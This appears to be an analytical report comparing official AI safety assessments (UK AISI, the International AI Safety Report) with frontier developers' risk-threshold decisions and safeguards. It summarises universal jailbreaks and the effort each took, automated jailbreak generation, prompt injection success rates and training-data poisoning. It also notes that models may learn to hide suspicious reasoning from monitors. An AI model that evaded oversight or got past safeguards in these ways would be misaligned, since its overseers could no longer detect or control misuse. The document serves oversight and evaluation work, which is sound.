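| Biology | Models beat experts on questions (early 2024) and at troubleshooting (mid-2024), and wrote feasible protocols (late 2024) | AI could give substantially more help with weapons than the internet alone, but larger studies must confirm this | Anthropic used ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025); OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 as High (July and August 2025); Google DeepMind reported an alert for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) |
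| Chemistry | Models beat experts on questions (third quarter of 2024) | Evaluators had paid less attention to chemistry than to biology | The biology decisions also covered chemistry |
| Cyber | A model first completed an expert-level task (April 2025), but models still struggled with multi-stage attacks (December 2025) | Skills had improved, and AI had mainly sped up or scaled existing kinds of attack | Google DeepMind reported an alert but judged the level not reached (2025); OpenAI declared High (February 2026) and Critical (September 2026) |
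| Autonomy | Models passed over 60% of selected self-replication tasks (summer 2025) but were unlikely to replicate in the real world | AI systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control | No developer reported reaching a threshold for AI research (2025) |

### Biology

AISI's tests, the International Report and all three developers broadly agree, but the dates are harder to reconcile. Models had already passed several of AISI's milestones when Anthropic became the first developer to add precautionary safeguards, with the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

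| Milestone in AISI's tests | When a model first reached it | Time until Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Beating experts on biology questions | First quarter of 2024 | 14 to 17 months |
| Beating experts at written troubleshooting | Mid-2024 | About 11 months |
| Writing protocols that graders judged feasible | Late 2024 | 5 to 8 months |
| Beating experts at troubleshooting from images | Second quarter of 2025 | Within two months, before or after |

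Some of these intervals may be too long, because AISI tested later versions of some older models but dated them by their original release. OpenAI had meanwhile raised its rating of biological risk from low to medium for o1 in September 2024.

In May 2024, AISI published a snapshot showing rough parity with experts, but it did not publish its evidence on troubleshooting, protocols and images until December 2025, after all the decisions in the table. The developers therefore did not ignore a public warning, though they may have known more than the public because AISI had been sharing results with them privately.

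One explanation for the delay is that beating experts on a test is different from reaching a threshold, which concerns what a novice could do with the model's help. Anthropic's choices fit this explanation. It released Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day, but gave Sonnet 4 only its baseline protections. By the end of the year, AISI reported that every frontier model it tested beat experts at troubleshooting. If Sonnet 4 was one of them, that skill alone cannot have been the reason Anthropic gave Opus 4 stronger protections.

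Another explanation is that developers gave more weight to skills that models acquired later. Anthropic relied partly on a trial in which people planned how to acquire a weapon, and Google DeepMind relied on experts who worked through attack scenarios. OpenAI also tested whether models could use tools, for example to order materials. These tests are closer to AISI's protocol tasks than to its question sets, and the protocol tasks imply a delay of only five to eight months. A company could easily need that long to notice the change, test its next model and prepare safeguards.

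Developers may also have acted late. The best evidence is OpenAI's o3, which came out in April 2025 and outscored 94% of the expert virologists on SecureBio's test, but OpenAI did not treat any model as High until ChatGPT agent in July. The developers' precautionary reasoning makes such a delay harder to defend, because by that reasoning expert-level troubleshooting skill in mid-2024 might have been enough to justify acting. However, effective safeguards take time to build, which was part of Anthropic's reason for adopting its protections early.

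The later skills probably account for most of the delay at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. At OpenAI, a real delay of about three months is plausible. The estimate from the biology questions is longer, at 14 to 17 months, because a model may match experts on those questions and still be far from any threshold.

### Chemistry

The developers based their decisions about chemistry mostly on biology. They either used biological tests as a guide to both domains or combined the two in one threshold.

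The official findings don't fill the gap in chemistry, because AISI's published chemistry results cover only written advice. The International Report states that chemistry has received less attention, and supports this by citing three company documents, including Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4. The official warning about missing chemistry tests therefore relies largely on what the developers had reported.

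The gap matters most where a developer decided that a model needed no extra safeguards. When Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under its baseline protections, it in effect also judged that the model needed no extra safeguards against chemical weapons use. Outsiders cannot check that judgement against any published official result.

### Cyber

A model first completed one of AISI's expert-level cyber tasks in April 2025, about ten months before OpenAI first designated a model High in cybersecurity, in February 2026. These results conflict less than this gap suggests, because an expert-level task is a single difficult problem, whereas OpenAI's High threshold concerns bottlenecks to large-scale attack. Models that seldom captured the second or third flag on AISI's cyber range probably could not automate a whole attack on a well-secured target.

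Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had triggered an alert but had not reached the capability level. This is consistent with the same results, in which models succeeded at individual hard tasks but failed at longer attacks.

The first reason to doubt the developers' conclusions is that their own tests may have missed some capabilities. Bengio and colleagues write that third parties have reportedly used scaffolding to reveal greater cyber skills in some models than pre-deployment tests had measured. One of the two sources they cite concerns XBOW, an AI hacking agent. AISI's tests don't fully solve this problem, because AISI doesn't always build a scaffold specifically for each model either. AISI and the developers could therefore agree with each other and both underestimate a model.

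The other reason is the wording of the threshold. OpenAI gives automating a whole operation as an example of removing a bottleneck, but there are other ways to remove one. Bengio and colleagues reviewed attack trends between 2024 and 2025 and judged that AI's contribution to the theft of data and credentials was limited and probably secondary to other factors. But they added that some attackers would have been unlikely to launch their attacks without AI, which means AI had removed a bottleneck for them. Whether this amounted to "large-scale attack" is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI made that judgement itself.

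In 2026, the order changed, and OpenAI's announcements came before AISI's results. OpenAI announced its High designation on 5 February, two days after the International Report came out and about two months before AISI first reported a model completing a simulated attack on a whole company network. It announced the Critical designation for GPT-6 Astra on 1 September, three months before AISI published the model's results on the hardened Zero Energy network.

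However, OpenAI may not have reached the second conclusion alone. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes a letter in which AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that AISI had tested Astra before its release. OpenAI could have seen some of AISI's results before it decided, although the public record does not show which ones.

The Zero Energy result only partly supports the Critical designation. OpenAI's definition requires either success against many hardened critical systems or new kinds of attack on hardened targets, whereas Zero Energy is one simulated network with no human defenders. The result is strong evidence that OpenAI was not overcautious in August, when it said it could not rule out Critical, but weaker evidence that the model met every part of the definition.

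There is less to compare for Anthropic's models because the company had no formal cyber threshold in 2025. AISI's results show that Claude Mythos Preview was unusually capable, as Anthropic said, but they can't show whether Anthropic assigned it to the right level.

### Autonomy and AI research

On loss of control, the official assessments and the developers all place 2025 models below the danger level. Bengio and colleagues add that most leading developers now test new models for relevant capabilities, so the developers' conclusions are at least based on tests.

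But AISI's most detailed autonomy results are about self-replication, whereas the developers' thresholds for AI research are about replacing researchers or speeding up their work. A model could be very good at one and poor at the other. AISI's simplified AI research tasks would have been a much better check on the developers' conclusions, but AISI published almost nothing about those tasks. The agreement about whether models have reached these thresholds therefore rests mostly on the developers' own tests.

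By late 2026, AISI was expressing more concern in public than developers were in their threshold reports. In its November letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, it wrote that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it described itself as "highly uncertain". AISI also wrote that AI improvement without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Anthropic had reported in June that it found no sustained doubling in the speed of its AI research.

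These statements do not contradict each other, because Anthropic described what had already happened and AISI warned about where current trends might lead. The plausible range of METR's later estimate includes values above and below a doubling, so it does not settle whether Anthropic would reach the same conclusion again. AISI's letter relied heavily on figures from Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is not an independent measurement of how much AI was speeding up research.

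### The missing verdicts

In the biology and chemistry part of the Trends Report, AISI says it continues to assess capabilities "relative to labs' own risk thresholds". Those assessments would answer the question directly, but AISI does not publish their conclusions there.

This secrecy goes back to AISI's first months. In February 2024, techUK (2024) wrote that AISI would keep detailed results and methods private to prevent manipulation. That is a good reason to withhold test questions, but a weaker reason to withhold whether a model was below, near or above its developer's threshold, which would reveal very little about the tests. It probably matters more that AISI depends on the companies' goodwill, which a public disagreement could damage, and that it is not a regulator, so it has no formal role in judging whether companies follow their own rules.

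AISI sometimes publishes results for named models, but rarely for the models and domains that developers' 2025 decisions concerned. Its index of posts up to 26 October 2026 lists no separate evaluation of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

| Period | Named models in AISI's index | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| November and December 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's o1 | Pre-release evaluations with the American institute |
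| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 | Alignment, meaning whether the models act as their developers and users intend |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Cyber capabilities |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Kimi K3 | Cyber capabilities of open-weight models |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Unsanctioned attacks in simulations |

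The alignment tests of November 2025 are a useful addition, but they measure how a model tends to behave, while the developers base their thresholds for weapons on what a model can do. A perfectly well-behaved model could still reach one of those thresholds if a user got past its safeguards.

The 2024 evaluation of o1 is an example of how official and developer findings on a single model might be compared. In OpenAI's own tests, described earlier, o1 did much better than GPT-4o on questions about biological weapons. Raconteur, a business magazine, reported that AISI found o1 about as capable as GPT-4o overall and nearly equal to it in biological research.

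These results would be consistent if the tests measured different things. A model might reason much better about planning an attack without being much better at routine biological research. Raconteur's article is a second-hand account and gets the year of AISI's founding wrong, so its details need some caution. Even so, readers would have thought o1 was a large advance in biology if they saw only OpenAI's numbers, and little change if they saw only AISI's. For the 2025 models, they can see only the developers' results.

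Aggregate results cannot replace the missing comparisons. Suppose AISI tested ten models and the best scored far above the experts. This would show that a developer of a leading model had reason to be careful, but the other nine models could have scored anywhere below the best. If a developer of one of those nine had concluded that its model was safe, the chart would not show whether the developer was right.

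### How independent is the agreement?

Agreement between two assessments is much stronger evidence if they have separate sources. As an invented example, suppose 20% of models are dangerous, and an assessment raises concern about 80% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones. If one assessment raises concern about a model, the chance that it is dangerous rises to 40%. If a second, independent assessment agrees, the chance rises to 64%. If the second assessment merely repeats the first, the chance stays at 40%, and a reader who treats the two as independent will overestimate it.

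The International Report repeats some of the developers' evidence. It uses documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for its chart showing the best models approaching or beating experts on biology and chemistry benchmarks. In the chapter on biological and chemical risks, Bengio and colleagues cite the same Anthropic document on Claude Opus 4 eight times. It is their source for the company's decision and for the trial in which models gave substantial help. It is also one of three sources for their conclusion that AI could help substantially more than the internet alone. For the claim that models let novices find and understand relevant information faster than internet searches, it is their only source.

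The developers' decisions also serve as evidence. Bengio and colleagues list the precautionary releases of 2025 among the year's key developments, under the heading of growing concern about biological weapons, and a separate box describes each company's decision. The box is accurate and useful, but it reports what the companies concluded without assessing whether they were right. A reader could easily mistake it for an expert panel's endorsement.

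The three developers also reviewed a draft, but nothing suggests that they changed the conclusions. The larger problem is that the writers could only synthesise existing evidence, so they depended on what the developers had published.

This criticism has limits, because Bengio and colleagues also cite SecureBio's virology test and treat the developers' evidence as provisional. They note that companies report their evaluations in varying detail or withhold them, and say that larger studies must confirm the main finding.

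AISI's tests are a better check because AISI wrote its own questions, recruited its own experts and graded the answers itself. Results on its private biology questions follow the same pattern as the companies' benchmarks, so the claim that models now beat specialists on written tests has independent support. AISI's trial of protocol writing also supports Anthropic's finding that models help people to plan, but both trials measured only written work.

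Developers' conclusions are also not fully independent of AISI's. In its factsheet on the Trends Report, the UK government says AISI's findings inform its daily contact with AI companies and help them make deployment decisions. If a developer added safeguards after a warning from AISI, outsiders could not tell whether the two organisations had reached the same conclusion separately. AISI's influence is good for safety, and preventing harm matters more than producing clean evidence, but it makes agreement between AISI and developers less informative.

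### Who controls access

AISI can test an unreleased model only if its developer allows it. AISI says developers give it access through an API, which lets it send requests to a model running on the company's own computers. The version it tests sometimes has different safeguards from the public one, which helps AISI measure capabilities because refusals would otherwise hide what the model can do. But the developer chooses which model AISI sees, and for how long before release.

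The weakness of this arrangement became public in September 2026. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving AISI access beforehand. ITPro describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. De Zoete wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment. A senior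 American official defended the request, saying that the companies were American and that the policy applied to every new frontier model.

De Zoete played down the loss, writing that AISI could still test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps", such as Astra. This is a reasonable defence of AISI's ability to follow the frontier in general, but a result for Astra is little evidence of whether the developer of Mythos 5.1 was right about that model.

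In October, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name them all. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes his admission that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

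The dispute does not affect the 2025 findings, which cover models released up to October of that year, but it does affect how to read later ones. If a company or its government withholds a model, AISI's charts will lack a point, and a reader who sees only a line of best results may not notice. The missing model could be one of the most capable, since governments most want to keep those to themselves, and the official record would then understate the pace of progress.

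### Outside checks on the developers' reports

Without AISI's verdicts, outsiders have to judge the developers by what they publish. The review described earlier found large gaps in their chemical and biological test reports, and readers would need much of the missing information to tell whether a model was correctly judged to be below a threshold.

Publishing more would solve only part of the problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that many details relevant to safety and security are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. It proposes that independent auditors verify developers' claims using secure access to non-public information, and evaluate the companies' practices as well as their models. It defines four levels of assurance, from AAL-1, which involves auditing a system over a limited period, to AAL-4, which involves continuous verification that would work even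 if someone were trying to deceive the auditors. According to the paper, even the best current outside reviews lack features that are standard in more established industries.

AISI's pre-release tests look closest to the lower end of this scale. They examine a system for a limited time and, as far as the published accounts show, do not check how the developer weighed its evidence. METR's study of Anthropic's research speed went further because it used internal company data. Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers have to trust METR's judgement instead of the company's, but that is still an improvement, since METR does not sell the model.

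According to Raconteur, OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models to AISI but complained that the British and American institutes use different methods. The complaint is reasonable. If two governments test the same model in different ways and reach different conclusions, a company can't tell which result should guide its decision, and it has to pay for both sets of tests. But different methods are less likely to share the same flaw, and developers could prepare more easily for a single standard test.

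The objection is also weaker as a defence of the developers' own conclusions, because their thresholds use different points of comparison. Even with a standard test, the three companies could draw three different conclusions from the same score.

In its November letter, AISI acknowledged that developers decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable and that outsiders often cannot check whether developers meet their own requirements, Inc. Russia reports. Burnham has since called for a system that lets independent experts check how developers manage their risks, according to ITPro. AISI plans to propose voluntary industry standards for monitoring, risk management and the transparency of automated research. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute is not seeking to mandate requirements, so a developer could still decline to let anyone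 check its conclusions.

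## How strong did the assessments find the safeguards to be?

During 2025, the best-protected models became much harder to misuse, but AISI's testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tried. Safeguards were strongest against requests about biological weapons, and much weaker on other subjects and at some companies. Open-weight models were the least protected, because anyone who downloads one can remove most of its safeguards.

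Once a developer can no longer make an inability claim, its case for release depends on its safeguards. AISI first gave developers a template for inability claims. Six months later, in May 2025, it published an example of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) based on safeguards against misuse. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections the same month.

Safeguards can affect how widely a company releases a model. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, share the same underlying model, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with the strongest safeguards it had ever used, but gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, only to a small number of trusted partners working on cyber defence. OpenAI also relied on stronger safeguards when it released GPT-6 Astra at the Critical cyber level, according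 to its *Safety overview* (2026).

### AISI's tests

Developers usually combine several safeguards. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, run separate monitoring models that block suspicious questions or answers, and look for malicious users and ban them. A jailbreak is an attack that gets past these defences, and a universal jailbreak works across a range of forbidden requests. For the Trends Report, AISI worked with the leading companies to test their defences and found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

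The answers AISI's testers obtained this way were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. A successful attacker therefore gets almost the full capability that AISI measured in its other tests. Since determined experts can get through, the amount of effort they need matters most.

In biology, AISI's expert needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one leading model and over 7 hours for another released six months later. AISI links such progress to the extra layers of safeguards that several companies had added, including new training methods and real-time monitoring, and to faster repair of the weaknesses that testers found.

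### What the 40-fold increase shows

AISI's figure of roughly 40 times comes from comparing 10 minutes with seven hours, which is 42 times as long. The result shows that at least one developer had built defences that took a specialist most of a working day to defeat. But it compares only two models, and AISI does not say whether they came from the same company, so it can't be used as a rate of progress. If effort rose 40-fold every six months, it would rise 1,600-fold in a year, and nothing in AISI's results suggests that. Computer Weekly described the increase as happening "across multiple model generations", which makes it sound more like a trend than it was.

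The expert also only had to find and apply an already public weakness for the first model, but had to develop a new attack for the second. Part of the improvement is therefore that well-known attacks no longer worked, which is valuable because it stops people who only copy what they find online. But an attacker has to discover a new jailbreak only once and can then share it. If someone had published the second attack, then until the developer fixed the weakness, the next person might have needed only minutes to get past the safeguards.

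AISI expects a novice to need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. That is reassuring about individuals working alone, but less so about states or well-funded groups, which could hire an expert. The comparison measures only whether the model complied with forbidden requests, not whether a novice could have understood the answers or used them in a laboratory.

### Uneven protection

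AISI's result depended heavily on which model and which requests it tested. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to jailbreak. AISI usually found it much easier to get help with harmful requests outside biology, partly because some monitoring models cover only one subject. Requests with many innocent uses are also harder to block without annoying legitimate users. Even within one subject, some systems answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

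AISI found that models' capability was only weakly related to how well they resisted attacks. It compared their scores on GPQA, a standard test of difficult science questions, with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. The R² was 0.097, which means that a straight line based on GPQA scores accounted for slightly less than 10% of the variation in attack success rates.

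AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money a developer puts into them. The low R² is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because it means only that capability explains little of the variation in safeguard strength. A more capable model could even be easier to misuse if its monitoring system hasn't kept up.

Evidence from outside government suggests that the differences between companies persisted in 2026. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, tested four leading models under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks based on publicly documented techniques against each model, and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The table shows the results from the press release, *FAR.AI Launches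 AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026).

| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | None | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | None | Over $14,200 |

The zeros show only that this set of fairly simple attacks failed. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyber attacks. The results for the other two models are stronger evidence about their safeguards, because the weaknesses were easy to find and rival developers already defend against the same techniques. An attacker can choose which model to use, so good safeguards at two companies offer limited protection if a third sells a similarly capable model without them.

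### The Second Key Update

AISI's tests cover individual systems, while the Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on safeguards in general. It similarly concluded that methods had improved during the year but that it was often uncertain how well they prevented harm in practice.

The assessments' best-known figure is that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. It comes from tests of prompt injection, which Bengio and colleagues define as giving a model inputs designed to circumvent its safeguards. Developers reported the success rates for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, and the rates fell slightly over that period. If the ten attempts were independent, a 50% chance of at least one success would mean that each attempt worked about 7%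 of the time. The chance of at least one success in fifty attempts would then be about 97%. A defence that stops 93% of attacks can therefore fail against someone who keeps trying, unless the developer notices the failed attempts and blocks the account.

This figure is consistent with AISI's seven hours because the prompt injection tests do not focus on biological misuse, where developers had concentrated their defences. The figure is not fully independent of AISI's work, since the data probably come from the same public competition that AISI used to compare capability with robustness.

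Bengio and colleagues also report that as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data can make it misbehave when it receives a particular prompt. The number seems to be roughly the same for small and large models. Developers train on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, so checking all of it is far harder than planting 250 documents. AISI did this research with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

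Because every safeguard has flaws, developers increasingly use several at once, a strategy known as defence in depth. If three layers each missed 10% of attacks independently, only one attack in a thousand would get through all three. But Bengio and colleagues cite research in which attackers designed separate attacks to defeat each layer. Against such attackers the failures are not independent, so three layers may add much less protection than this calculation suggests. Developers can also monitor a model by reading its written reasoning for signs of trouble, but if they use what they find to train the model, it may learn to hide the suspicious steps and still misbehave.

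The number of companies with safety frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12. Many of the commitments in these frameworks are voluntary, and a study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies kept them inconsistently. Companies did best at marking AI-generated content and worst at protecting model weights from theft. Poor weight security seriously weakens a case for release that depends on safeguards, because someone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards as easily as from an open-weight model.

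Few companies check whether their measures work outside tests. The OECD examined 20 organisations that report on how they manage AI risks and found that few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their controls led to better outcomes. Other studies found that even leading developers often had no system for linking real incidents to their safety documents. Several governments, including the EU and China, had introduced rules on testing and transparency, but Bengio and colleagues considered it too early to judge the results.

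### Official findings from 2026

The second edition of the International Report, published in February 2026, did not change this assessment. Bengio and colleagues wrote that researchers had improved safeguards since January 2025 but fundamental limitations remained. They called the shortage of evidence about real-world use a key challenge for policymakers, and noted that developers differ widely in how much they disclose.

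Two weeks later, AISI announced that it had developed an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This makes the 40-fold figure harder to interpret, because hours of expert work measure difficulty well only while experts have to do the work by hand. An attacker with a similar tool would need computing time more than skill. Developers can also use such a technique to find and fix weaknesses before release.

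On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the American government imposed export controls on both models. It had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

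Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor. In its own tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. It still trained a new monitoring model, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the most favourable official judgement of any developer's safeguards, but the public learned of it from Anthropic, which built them.

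The two sides had no agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak was. With Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other partners, Anthropic has proposed judging a jailbreak by four things:

- how far it takes the attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort it takes to use in a real attack
- how easily someone else could find it

AISI's 2025 comparison mainly covers breadth and the difficulty of discovery. It doesn't measure how much an attacker would gain over existing tools, which was the central question in the dispute over Fable 5.

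*Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages seem to describe the model's own refusals, and OpenAI adds monitoring models and later checks for misuse. Those additional safeguards may be why GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks despite its lower refusal rate.

### How much time safeguards can buy

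AISI argues that safeguards can delay misuse, but does not expect them to prevent all of it. The cost of building a model with a given capability falls quickly, so once a leading model has a dangerous skill, more and more developers will be able to build models that have it, and some will not protect them well. Until then, strong safeguards on the most capable models can keep the skill away from most attackers. AISI calls this period an "adaptation buffer", during which governments and companies can strengthen their defences and put the technology to beneficial use.

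The buffer ends as soon as attackers find a practical way past the leading models' safeguards, a rival releases a comparable model with weak safeguards, or an open-weight model catches up. A single careful developer can do little about the last two, so the argument works best for a model well ahead of its competitors.

The Trends Report estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months. The four-month figure comes from a general index of benchmarks, and the eight-month figure is an upper bound based on METR's time horizons. AISI suggests that the gap may be smaller on the index because trailing developers tune their models for popular benchmarks, or because open models have more trouble with long tasks. AISI's cyber results from July 2026 fit the second explanation, since the open-weight model GLM-5.2 lagged further behind on simulated attacks than on short tasks.

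The cyber gap was by then four to seven months, narrower than in 2025, which left defenders less time to prepare. The true gap may be slightly smaller, because AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open-weight models. AISI warns against applying the result to other subjects and has published no comparable estimate for biology. A few months may be enough to fix known software flaws, but new vaccines or laws on DNA screening would usually take longer.

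Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that freely available models had already closed the gap with the frontier. Official measurements, including UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), do not support this. But Uren's practical advice holds even if the gap is real, because organisations with only a few months to prepare need to start now.

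The delay would matter less if open-weight models could have lasting safeguards. So far, users can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals and switch off any monitoring. Researchers have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but the Second Key Update cites studies in which training on fewer than 100 examples restored it.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data looks more promising, since the model never learns it. AISI tested this approach on open-weight protein models and reported in October 2026 that it removed the unwanted capability and left the useful ones largely intact. But the protection did not necessarily survive further training, so someone with the missing data and enough skill might be able to restore the capability.
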